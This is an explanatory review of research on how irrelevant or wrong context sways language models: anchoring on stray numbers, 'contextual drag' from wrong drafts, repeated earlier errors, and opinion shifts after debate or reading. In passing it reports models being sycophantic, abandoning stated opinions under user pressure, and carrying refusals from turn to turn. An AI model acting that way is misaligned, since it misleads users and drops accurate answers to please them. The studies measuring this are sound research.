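Liu and Chu extended the work to whole sentences and to 26 open models from seven families. In the Qwen3 family, the effect shrank somewhat as the models grew. When a survey-style opinion appeared in the context, the smallest model gave each token of that opinion, on average, about 50 times its usual probability, compared with about 28 times for a model with 32 billion parameters. But the opinion also raised the probability of a different sentence that took a favourable position on an unrelated survey question, and this increase grew with model size, from about 6% per token to about 31%. Liu and Chu conclude that small models mostly copy words and that larger ones rely more on topic and style, which fits Smilga's finding about semantic leakage.

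Putting a true but irrelevant sentence before a factual question lowered average accuracy from 74.1% to 55.9% across six models, three base and three instruction-tuned. Most of the loss came from the base models. When "Paris is part of France" came before questions like "Which country is Tokyo in?", accuracy fell by between six and seven points for the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, while Mistral-7B's did not fall. A false sentence about the subject of the question, such as "Tokyo is part of France", lowered average accuracy further, to 46.5%. But such a sentence is misinformation rather than irrelevant text, and a model may sometimes be right to believe what a user tells it.

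Instruction tuning reduced the damage on factual questions but was associated with more leakage in the koala prompts. The most likely explanation is that factual questions have right answers, which further training teaches a model to give. When a prompt asks for the occupation of a man who likes yellow, there is no right answer, and the training may favour whatever sounds specific.

Entrainment explains only part of the lost accuracy. On a narrower set of questions, accuracy was 77.5% without an irrelevant sentence and 60.7% with one. Switching off heads chosen separately for each type of fact cut entrainment to almost zero, but accuracy with the irrelevant sentence rose only to 62.1%. Switching off those heads also lowered accuracy by 6.8 points when there was no irrelevant sentence, but that is less than half of the remaining gap to 77.5%. A smaller set of heads, 2% to 4% of the total,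 appeared in the results for many types of fact. Switching off this shared set halved entrainment and raised accuracy with the irrelevant sentence to 64.5%.

Irrelevant text must therefore interfere in other ways too. In 2023, for example, Shi and others added irrelevant information to grade-school maths problems and found that models failed problems they could otherwise solve. If a problem about apples mentions the shopkeeper's age, a model can use the age in the calculation. This is an error about what the problem requires, and it can happen even if the age itself never becomes a likely answer.

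### Anchoring

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. People who had first seen the number 65 gave higher estimates than people who had first seen 10. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) tried this question and variants of it on six small open models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. The higher number usually raised the model's average estimate, but the size of the increase varied widely.

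*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) presents SynAnchors, a larger test with 100 questions chosen to be unfamiliar to common models. The test introduces the anchors in two ways.

In the first, which covers 60 questions, the anchor is part of the question. The model has to say whether the water used each year to grow avocados is higher or lower than 10.85 billion cubic metres, and then give its own estimate. In other runs the anchor is 3.65. The true value is 6.9. After 100 runs with each anchor, the researchers compute the Anchor Index:

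Anchor Index = | (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor) |

Suppose a model's median estimate is 8.5 after the high anchor and 4.9 after the low one. The estimates are 3.6 apart and the anchors are 7.2 apart, so the index is 3.6 / 7.2 = 0.5. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect on the estimates, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. People typically score between 0.4 and 0.6. The researchers count a model as anchored on a question if the index is above 0.4 and the difference is statistically significant.

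In the other 40 questions, an unrelated number comes first. In one prompt, 939 is the number of socks in a drawer, and the question is how many billion trees there are in the Amazon rainforest (about 390). The measure here is the average relative difference between answers with and without the irrelevant number. If a model answers 400 without the sock number and 500 with it, the relative difference is 0.25. The threshold is 0.2, again with a significance test.

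The table gives the share of questions on which some of the 11 models were anchored, according to Huang and colleagues.

| Model | Number in the question | Irrelevant number | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 50.0% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.7% | 67.5% | 57.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3% | 20.0% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
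| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning on | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

The figures for the smallest model are shaky. It gave so few usable answers that its 50% appears to rest on just two questions.

The measure for irrelevant numbers is also rather crude. It records the size of each change but not the direction, so it counts answers that move away from the anchor. It also counts random variation. A model whose answers vary widely can exceed 0.2 even if the socks have no effect, and a small systematic shift is then enough to classify it as anchored. This probably inflates the figures for the weakest models. Other design choices could matter as much. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) varies the model, the system prompt, the distance of the anchor, the way the prompt delivers it, the question and the treatment of outliers, which gives 2,430 versions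 of one anchoring test.

### Did the models treat the number as a hint?

The two halves of SynAnchors use different thresholds, so GPT-4o's 36.7% and 12.8% are not directly comparable, but the trends across models are. Stronger models largely ignore irrelevant numbers but still respond to the number in the question. Between Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-235B, the share of questions on which an irrelevant number had an effect fell from 67.5% to 5.0%, while the share for numbers in the question fell only from 47.7% to 33.3%.

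Shifting an answer toward a number in the question may be sensible, because such numbers are usually hints. In SynAnchors they are good hints, since the anchors lie between half and twice the true value. Someone with no idea how much water avocados need would do well to answer 10.85, which is only 57% too high. A model with an Anchor Index of 0.4 could therefore be using evidence soundly when it hasn't learned the answer.

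Another possible explanation is association alone. A number in the question has the same topic and unit as the answer, so it might have a stronger effect whether or not it is a good hint. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to present the same number once as a hint and once as noise.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, did this with much newer models. The 50 questions include 30 from SynAnchors, and the anchors are 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5. In one condition the prompt attributes the number to an unrelated random-number generator, and in the other to a reliable reference source. The index uses logarithms, so that it compares ratios instead of differences:

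Index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

The high anchor is always 2.25 times the low one. Qwen3-8B, a small model running without reasoning, had an index of about 0.95 for random numbers. Its estimates after the high anchor were about 2.15 times its estimates after the low one, so it practically repeated a number that the prompt had described as random. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had an index of 0.04, which means its estimates after the two anchors differed by about 3%. The averages for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were also small.

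Some of these low scores may occur because the models could already answer the questions without relying on any anchor. In a preliminary round, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered so many questions correctly that Jhang did not run the planned significance tests on them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed this screening and still showed no statistically reliable pull from random numbers. This is better evidence that such numbers don't shift its answers, though a test of 50 questions could miss a small effect.

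In another of Jhang's experiments, the models judged which of two everyday options was better for a person, a question with no right answer to memorize. Labelling one option as the status quo, with a note that the label was random, had little effect on several of the models. Advice from an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances shifted every model's judgments by more than five percentage points. This suggests that these models can distinguish, at least roughly, between information and noise when the prompt makes the difference explicit.

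Anchors have the most influence when a model has little other relevant information. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), gpt-oss-120b had a median anchoring index of exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. The paper initially called this effect mechanical, but now gives equal weight to the interpretation that using the only number available is rational. Related work by Owusu and Feldman suggests that a model's confidence matters more than its correctness. Models could resist an anchor when they were confidently wrong, but unsure models were susceptible even when they were right. Bayes' rule would also give an anchor more weight when the initial belief is weak, but only if the anchor is evidence.

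An irrelevant number can shift the answers of a model that reasons well on other tests. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a test that stated the total of two dice before presenting a shoplifting case. Changing the total changed the average sentence implied by the choices of Jev, an AI decision model. Yet Jev chose the right option in all 500 responses to each of nine trick questions whose intuitive answers are wrong. Unlike those questions, sentencing has no single correct answer, which leaves more room for a stray number to affect the choice.

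### Where the anchor acts inside a model

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, traced anchoring through four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options and put a sentence containing a slot machine's number, the anchor, before each question. In the control prompts, a string of Xs with the same token length replaced the number, so prompt length could not explain any difference. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, high anchors moved the average answer up by 20% of the range of options, and low anchors moved it down by 14%. The shifts in the Llama models were between 2% and 6%.

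The models answered with a letter, such as C. Seeing the number 49 could make the token "49" more probable, but that alone would not favour the letter labelling that option. The model has to connect the number in the slot-machine sentence to the matching option, so simple entrainment can't fully explain this result.

To find the connection, the researchers treated each model as a network of attention heads and other components that pass information to one another. They measured anchoring by the gap between the logits of the correct option and the anchor's option, and ranked the connections by how much each seemed to contribute to the change in that gap. They then ran the control prompt, left the top-ranked connections unchanged, and replaced the activity everywhere else with activity from the anchored prompt. If the gap stays close to its control value, those few connections carry most of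 the anchor's influence.

The best method for ranking connections scored above 0.91 out of 1 on a measure of how much of the gap survives as the set of connections grows. Methods that ranked whole components scored between 0.36 and 0.71. This suggests that anchoring depends on particular routes between components more than on a few biased components. About two-thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for high and low anchors, so each model seems to use largely the same route for both.

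The route's location varies between model families. It was mostly in the early layers in the Llama models, as Huang and colleagues also found in a smaller analysis of ten questions on one Llama model, but in the middle and later layers in the Qwen models. Further training can also change the route. For low anchors, the top 5% of connections in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B recovered 92% of the gap, but choosing connections by the instruction-tuned version's ranking recovered only 29%. A map of one model therefore may not fit its successor, and is even less certain to fit the much larger models in current products.

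### Does longer reasoning help?

Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning offers some protection, because the two models that write a long chain of thought had the lowest totals, but the margin is small. DeepSeek-R1 was anchored slightly less often than GPT-4o when the anchor was in the question (19 of 60 questions versus 22), and slightly more often when the number was irrelevant (6 of 40 versus 5 of 39). DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o also come from different companies and differ in much besides reasoning.

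*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models more directly. It tested models from four families, in two cases by switching reasoning on and off in the same model. The models made 30 short management decisions covering six biases, including anchoring and framing. Each decision came in two versions that differed only in an irrelevant feature, and the score was the distance between a model's average choices on the two, from 0 to 1. Scores without reasoning were mostly around 0.25. Reasoning raised them by 0.031 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.010 to +0.074. The interval includes zero, so reasoning may have made no difference, and any improvement was probably small.

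Raising the limit on reasoning didn't reliably help either, although the models often left much of the limit unused. With limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 437, 575 and 620. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whatever the limit. For these two models, the study mainly compares a little reasoning with none. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoned at greater length, sometimes averaging over 2,500 tokens on a question, but their scores did not reliably fall as the reasoning grew longer.

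Anchoring was the only one of the six biases that moved the models in the same direction as people. Most of the others tended to move them the opposite way, so a model's sensitivity to irrelevant features need not match human psychology. The study had only five anchoring questions, too few to show much about how reasoning affects anchoring in particular.

Reasoning should reduce anchoring most when the model can work out the answer independently, as in arithmetic. A management decision can't be worked out this way, so the anchor may remain one of the few definite figures available. Reasoning may even strengthen an anchor, because a model that starts by discussing it repeats the number, and later steps can build on it. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned the anchor more often on the questions where Huang and colleagues counted the model as anchored, but the mentions may not have caused the anchoring,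 since a number that already influences the answer is also more likely to come up in the reasoning.

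## Why do models repeat mistakes they can see in the conversation?

A wrong solution in the context can mislead a model more than a stray number can, because it gives the model a line of argument to follow. Many systems have a model write an answer, read it back and improve it, which only works if the model can recover from a bad first attempt. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contextual Drag* that models often can't. They use the term "contextual drag" for the tendency of a wrong solution in the context to cause similar errors in later reasoning.

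The experiments covered 11 models that write a long chain of thought before answering. The eight tasks were four sets of competition mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), general-knowledge questions (MMLU-Redux), a code-reasoning test (CRUXEval-I) and an arithmetic puzzle, the Game of 24. The three commercial models, GPT-5 and two versions of Google's Gemini, were tested only on the mathematics because of cost.

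The wrong drafts were real attempts by the three open models that did best on each task, with the chain of thought removed. The researchers kept only problems on which those models had produced at least two right and two wrong answers, which left between 10 and 21 of the 30 problems in each mathematics set and 569 of the 2,629 general-knowledge questions. A draft can affect the outcome most on problems like these, so the losses over a whole benchmark would probably be smaller.

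Each model then tried every problem 16 times as a clean-slate run, 16 times with one wrong draft in the prompt and 16 times with two. The prompts with drafts told the model to check each draft step by step, give a verdict on it, and then write a correct solution, reusing any sound ideas. These are some of the scores on problems from the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT):

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
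|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% | 64.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.0% | 48.5% | 49.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 58.6% | 20.5% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.3% | 34.2% | 32.7% |

Most open models lost 10 to 20 percentage points on the mathematics, but there were exceptions. On the 2024 HMMT problems, for example, Qwen3-8B rose from 21.9% with no draft to 27.0% with two wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro's scores hardly changed, but it was already solving nearly every problem, so the test is little guide to how it would perform on problems it finds hard. Small differences between the commercial models are also weak evidence. The published table lists the same three scores for both Gemini models on another set, AIME 2025, which looks more like a copying error than a coincidence.

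### Is it a mistake to be misled by a wrong draft?

A fall in accuracy after reading wrong drafts doesn't by itself show bad reasoning. The drafts came from competent models, whose answers to a hard problem are evidence about the right answer. Suppose that half of all drafts are right, that a right draft raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 90%, and that a wrong one lowers it to 40%. The model then averages 65% with drafts, 5 points better than without them, even though an experimenter who showed it only wrong drafts would record a 20-point loss. Cheng and colleagues found that correct drafts generally produced large gains.

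For gpt-oss-20b, though, the harm outweighed the benefit. When it repeatedly revised its own answers, whether or not the first was right, its accuracy gradually declined. When the researchers instead took the most common answer from many independent attempts, accuracy rose with the number of attempts. So the model could often find the right answer, but was less likely to do so with its previous attempt in context.

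Much of gpt-oss-20b's loss in the main experiment came from the instruction to check the draft. The clean-slate prompt had neither the draft nor this instruction, so the comparison changes two things at once. When Cheng and colleagues kept the wrong draft but removed the instruction, gpt-oss-20b scored 42.3% on the 2025 HMMT problems instead of 20.5%. On AIME 2025 it scored 46.6% instead of 18.8%, not far below the 51.9% it scored with no draft. Removing the instruction made little difference to Nemotron-32B on the HMMT problems and lowered its score on the science questions by ten points. For gpt-oss-20b, the fall from 58.6% to 42.3% on the HMMT problems is therefore a better estimate of the effect of a wrong draft alone than the fall to 20.5%, and it is still large.

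### What carries over from the draft

The Game of 24 lets researchers measure how closely a new attempt resembles an old one. The player must combine four whole numbers, using each once, to make 24. Any attempt can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and an operation at each fork. The tree edit distance between two attempts is the smallest number of changes that turns one tree into the other, where a change inserts, deletes or relabels one node.

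With the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, a wrong draft might be ((1 + 2) × 3) × 4, which makes 36 instead of 24. Changing the first × to + gives ((1 + 2) + 3) × 4, which makes 24, so this solution is at distance 1 from the draft. Another solution, (1 + 3) × (2 + 4), is at distance 4 because it takes two relabellings to swap the 2 and the 3, one deletion to remove the inner ×, and one insertion to put a + above the last two numbers.

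For each problem, the researchers measured how far the model's answers were from a wrong draft, both when the model had read the draft and when it had not. The answers were closer to the draft when the model had read it. This was still true when the prompt contained two drafts, and when it no longer invited the model to reuse sound ideas.

Staying close to a wrong draft can be sensible, since a near miss may need only a small fix, like the correct one-step repair in the example. But accuracy fell sharply on the same puzzles, from 76% to 33% for Qwen3-8B, so many of the models were staying near the draft without repairing it. The average distance also falls if some answers simply repeat the draft. Runs where the model had already judged the draft wrong give stronger evidence, because plain copying is unlikely there. The answers in those runs still generally stayed closer to the draft.

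### When the model knows that the draft is wrong

If contextual drag were only misplaced trust, telling the model that the draft is wrong should remove it. Cheng and colleagues rewrote the prompt to state, several times and in capitals, that the draft's final answer was incorrect and that the model must not copy it. They also went back to the original runs and picked out those in which the model itself had given the verdict "Incorrect". The table compares both with the earlier results on the 2025 HMMT problems:

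| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Draft labelled wrong | Model judged draft wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.0% | 48.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 58.6% | 20.5% | 27.1% | 33.9% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% | 77.1% | 85.7% |
| Nemotron-7B | 63.1% | 54.2% | 59.2% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% | 42.9% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.3% | 34.2% | 33.9% | 46.3% |

Across six open models and eight tasks, accuracy was lower with a labelled draft than with no draft in 42 of 48 cases. The label recovered most of the lost accuracy for the two Nvidia Nemotron models, but it lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy further on all four mathematics sets. On AIME 2024, gpt-oss-120b scored 66% with no draft, 44% with an unlabelled wrong draft and 25% with a labelled one. The paper does not explain why.

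Five of the six exceptions came from the general-knowledge questions, where labelled drafts raised scores above those with no draft. Cheng and colleagues note that these questions depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, but elimination probably helped too, since the questions are multiple-choice and a model that knows one option is wrong has fewer left to choose from. The science questions are also multiple-choice, yet all six models did worse on them with a draft than without one, so the draft did more harm than the raw scores suggest.

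This is a clear failure of the correction test. If a model can recognize that a draft is wrong, it can always ignore the draft and start again, so its answers shouldn't be worse than they would be without the draft. However, the prompt still made the model check the draft, and some of the loss may come from that extra work. A control prompt that asked for an equally long check of an unrelated solution would have helped measure how much.

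The results in the last column look better, but they are biased upward because a model is more likely to spot the error when it understands the problem. These runs should therefore beat the average clean-slate run even if the draft has no effect. Yet accuracy was below the clean-slate level in 27 of 48 cases, including seven of the eight tasks for gpt-oss-20b. Nemotron-7B was more accurate than its clean-slate level on seven of the eight. We can't tell from these runs whether the Nemotron models benefit from rejecting a wrong draft or only appear to because of the selection, but the runs do show that drag after a correct verdict isn't universal.

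The researchers suggest that attention-based models lack any way to truly reset their reasoning. That seems too strong. The wrong draft does stay in the context after the model rejects it, and every later token can still draw on it. But the Nemotron models have the same basic design and recover much better, so training must matter a good deal. (The paper's own attempts at retraining and filtering recovered part of the loss.)

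### Wrong answers from users and from earlier turns

In ordinary conversations, nobody labels the error. A user proposes a wrong answer in good faith, or the assistant makes a mistake and the user doesn't notice. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) imitated both situations. In one, the user adds a suggested answer to the question. In the other, the user asks a question that already appears one or more times in the conversation, each time with the same wrong answer from the assistant.

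Their headline result is a drop of 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding for three commercial models. These are relative losses averaged over the models, and the mathematics average hides a wide range. The scores below are for 43 spatial-reasoning problems about shapes:

| Model | No error | Assistant's error, twice | User's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 38.1% | 41.3% |
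| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 79.3% | 68.6% |

GPT-4.1 lost nearly two-thirds of its accuracy when earlier assistant turns contained errors, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost about 6%. Claude was more easily misled by the user than by mistakes attributed to it.

The coding figure needs more caution because Nam and colleagues tested each model on 50 problems it had failed on its first try. The comparison with and without errors is fair within that set, but these are the problems on which the model's output is least certain and probably easiest to influence. Success rates on such problems are also low, so a modest change in percentage points is a large relative change. A fall from 20% to 12%, for instance, is a relative fall of 40%. We can't infer from this result how often a wrong suggestion would spoil code that the model normally gets right.

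#### More repetitions, more errors

The researchers tested three small open models on six sets of multiple-choice questions, varying the number of repetitions. Gemma-2-2B's average accuracy fell from 41% to 24% after one wrong answer and to 16% after five. Qwen3-4B's fell from 65% to 59% and then to 49%. In a related test on the science questions, they picked the planted answer at random from the wrong options. If the planted answer had no influence, about a third of a model's errors would match it by chance. After ten repetitions, 75% to 99% of errors matched it, depending on the model.

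When one source repeats an answer, the repetitions add hardly any evidence that it is right. If anything, a user who keeps asking the same question is hinting that the answer was wrong. The growing effect of repetition makes more sense if the model is predicting how the text will continue. In a transcript where the assistant has given the same answer five times, the most likely continuation is the same answer again, so a model can predict the text correctly and still fail the user.

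Nam and colleagues also report that a model's ability to solve a problem only weakly protects it from the effect of earlier errors. This holds for many of the small models and for GPT-4.1, whose accuracy on a problem without errors correlated at only 0.13 to 0.22 with its accuracy after errors. The correlation was 0.70 or more for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.52 to 0.74 for Claude. Those two models mostly still solved the problems they knew how to solve, as we would expect if they correctly treated the errors as weak evidence.

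#### Correct examples and changed opinions

A correct answer in the context can also make a model's outputs less varied. The researchers rewrote a working solution to each of five coding problems using a different approach, then asked each model for 50 programs with and without this sample in the conversation. One problem asks whether a single swap can put three letters in order, and its sample just lists all six arrangements with their answers. Claude never used this approach without the sample, but used it in all 50 attempts after seeing it. On the first three problems, Claude wrote 13, 3 and 27 different programs without the sample, but only one per problem after seeing it five times.

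Five problems are too few to support a general rate, and convergence isn't always harmful. In another problem, the player may add one to any digit in a list and wants the largest possible product. The sample adds one to the smallest digit, which is simpler than trying every digit in turn, so a model that adopts it improves its answer. Two of the five samples would crash as printed. One calls a function that doesn't exist, and Claude corrected the call when it adopted that sample's approach, so in this case at least it did more than copy.

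The same effect appeared with opinions. On 56 controversial claims, such as whether employers should be allowed to monitor their staff, the three commercial models gave their less common answer under 5% of the time. When the user argued for the opposite view, they switched in 18% of responses on average. When the conversation showed the assistant itself taking the opposite view, the average rose to 28%, and Claude switched in 40%. The experimenters had written that assistant turn, so models that switched were staying consistent with a position they had never taken.

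### Does the model get stuck in an internal state?

If earlier behaviour makes similar behaviour more likely, it might leave a trace inside the model. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) looked for such a trace in three open models. They simulated conversations in which each question resembled the one before, and tracked three behaviours from turn to turn: hallucination (here, any wrong factual answer), refusal, and sycophancy (going along with the user's view).

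Their measure of persistence adds two probabilities, the chance that a behaviour continues if it was present on the last turn and the chance that it stays absent if it was absent:

T = P(present | present) + P(absent | absent)

T is 1 plus the increase in a behaviour's probability when the last turn showed it, so a T of 1 means the last turn made no difference. On one dataset, a refusal followed another refusal 90% of the time and followed a compliant answer 33% of the time. That is a gap of 57 points, so T was 1.57. For wrong factual answers, the gap was only 12 or 13 points. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed similar patterns on factual questions and sycophancy, with T between 0.99 and 1.40.

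Most of this persistence may have nothing to do with the conversation. Neighbouring questions were similar by design, and a model that refuses one dangerous request will probably refuse a similar one, even in a new chat. Simhi and colleagues found that persistence mostly disappeared when they shuffled the topics. They took this as a sign that a coherent conversation strengthens the effect, but the same result would occur if the similarity between questions were the whole cause.

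They also ran a better test on one model, Llama-3.1-8B, comparing its responses to the same question after turns that did and didn't show the behaviour. The gap was 17 points on one refusal dataset and 5 on the other, about 3 points for wrong factual answers, and 13 to 20 points for sycophancy. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, which are averages over three models and a wider set of questions. Still, they suggest that the effect is real but much smaller, at least for refusals.

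*Old Habits Die Hard* recorded the model's hidden state, a long list of numbers, as it began each answer. It averaged the states with and without a behaviour separately, then measured the angle between the two averages. In Llama the angle was 54 to 67 degrees for refusal and 11 to 13 degrees for wrong answers. Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, the angle had a correlation of 0.78 with how strongly the behaviour persisted. The paper's plain-language summary calls this a "geometric trap" that holds the model in one region and makes it hard to change direction.

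The correlation doesn't establish a trap, because it mainly reflects that the points cluster by behaviour, with refusal high on both measures and hallucination low on both. In the shuffled conversations, the angles stayed about the same while the persistence faded, so a wide angle can't be enough to keep a model repeating a behaviour. A simpler reading is that the angle measures how distinctly a model represents a behaviour. When a behaviour switched on or off, the hidden state turned only about 77% of the way between the two averages. The shortfall could be a residue of the previous turn, or the turns on which behaviour switches could be less clear-cut cases.

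### Getting lost when instructions arrive in pieces

A model can also create the error that later misleads it, by answering before it has the facts. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses two to melting every 15 minutes. A model that answers before learning about the melting will say three hours. The right answer is five, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

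Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six tasks. Average performance was about 90% when models received the full instruction at once and 65% when they received it in pieces over several turns. To check that splitting the instructions hadn't garbled them, the researchers also gave models all the pieces in a single message. The multi-turn scoring was lenient in one way, because a conversation counted as a success as soon as any attempt was correct. They found that models wrote long replies, filled gaps with assumptions, offered full solutions too early, and then relied too heavily on those solutions when new information came in.

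Only the last of these is an effect of the model's own mistakes in the context, and the overall drop doesn't separate it from the others. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue instead that the root cause is a gap between what the user means and what the model takes the user to mean. They report that closing this gap greatly reduces the loss in a range of models. The two accounts are compatible, because a wrong guess about what the user wants leads to a wrong solution, which then stays in the context. If Liu and colleagues are right, though, preventing the first bad guess would help more than helping the model recover from it.

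### Does thinking break the pattern?

The best evidence that models can ignore earlier errors comes from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of many five-letter words. On every turn the user named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Most models did the first step almost perfectly, but their accuracy on individual steps fell as the conversation went on.

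To separate the effect of earlier mistakes from that of length, researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured its accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free history, any loss of accuracy is due to length, and models with over 200 billion parameters had almost none. As the share of errors rose, accuracy fell, even in the largest models. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Larger models may still be susceptible to it because they are also better at continuing whatever pattern their context contains.

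Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were the exception, and their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, may weaken its tendency to continue the text in the most likely way. The software also removed the thinking from earlier turns, so the model reasoned about each step from scratch, without referring back to its earlier answers. Ordinary models prompted to write out a chain of thought were still affected by earlier mistakes.

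This seems to contradict the work on contextual drag, where Qwen3 models lost accuracy even with thinking switched on. On AIME 2025, one wrong draft lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 55% to 31%. The kind of error probably explains the difference. In the adding task, earlier errors are bare numbers, and the model can easily do the next step without imitating them. A wrong draft is a plausible argument about the same problem the model is trying to solve, and the prompt includes an instruction to study it. Thinking seems to protect a model against continuing a pattern of errors, but much less against following a bad argument on a problem that is hard for it.

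Work by agents falls between the two, since an agent's history contains both failed actions and the reasoning behind them. Sinha and colleagues examined annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated how often the agent had kept repeating or building on an earlier mistake. Their estimates were about 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a shopping test) and 48% on ALFWorld (a set of simulated household tasks). They based these estimates on reading the records and had no comparison runs without the earlier mistakes. Some agents may have repeated a failed action only because they could not find a better one, and would have failed even with the earlier attempts deleted.

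## Do earlier discussions and reading change a model's opinions and an agent's actions?

Earlier text can shift a model's opinions and the choices an agent makes during a task, such as how many websites to visit before writing a report. Checking the answer key can show that a wrong draft led to a wrong answer on a maths problem, but opinions and most of an agent's choices have no answer key. A user who sees only the final reply may not notice that they have shifted.

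### Opinions after debate and reading

Geng and colleagues measured such shifts by asking a model for its opinion, giving it something to discuss or read, and then asking the same question again.

The discussions covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that an assistant might refuse on safety grounds. In one dilemma, street artists want to stage a loud performance before the city has processed all their permits. The researchers picked cases on which models from different companies took opposite sides. In the debates, each model argued for its own view. In the persuasion runs, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's mind with a single technique, such as presenting facts or citing respected figures.

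For the reading test, models summarized 14 political works, seven conservative and seven progressive, and answered 51 survey questions on topics such as gun control and rent control. The works ranged from Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* to Marx's *Capital*, cut off at 80,000 words. In a research version, the model searched the web for material about each work instead. The models read this material in their context windows and were not trained on it, so a new chat would start from their original opinions.

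In one test of the model's actions, it works at a border checkpoint and uses software tools to approve or deny an applicant whose documents are missing. A second model then judges which political position the choice supports.

The table shows the percentage of opinions and actions that changed:

| Model | Debate: opinions | Debate: actions | Reading: opinions | Reading: actions | Research: opinions | Research: actions |
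|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 | 10.8 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 25.6 | 9.5 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 10.8 |

Some of these numbers are approximate. The paper's main table lists averages of 13.5% for GPT-5's opinions after reading and 23.3% for Grok 4's actions, but its results for individual works imply about 10% and 33%.

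The measure of actions is also questionable. At the checkpoint, the judge counted a denial as support for stricter immigration controls, but an official of any political view might turn away an applicant without the required visa.

### How much of the change is ordinary variation?

A model that picks one side of a question 90% of the time will give a different answer on 18% of repeats (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even with no discussion or reading in between. Geng and colleagues did not subtract this variation from the changes they measured. For reading, they tested whether the share of changed answers was above zero. That share can't be negative, so random variation alone would produce a significant result.

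The research runs provide a rough upper limit on how much opinions change through ordinary variation. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its opinions after researching the works, so ordinary variation probably explains no more than that, and most of the change after reading must be real. By the same reasoning, reading accounts for at least 16 of Grok 4's 27 points of change and at least 8 of Claude's 18.

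The same comparison shows a much smaller difference for actions. Most models changed their actions about as often after research as after reading, as we would expect if the choices mostly varied by themselves. Grok 4 is an exception in the results for individual works. On average, 48% of its actions changed after it read the seven conservative works, compared with 21% after it researched them.

How the question is asked also affects the result. The researchers asked for positions on a scale from 0 to 100 as well as two-way choices, and a real change of mind should show up in both. After reading Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*, Grok 4 changed 47% of its two-way choices and moved an average of 55 points on the scale. After the seven progressive works, it changed about 20% of its two-way choices, but its average movement on the scale was never much more than one point.

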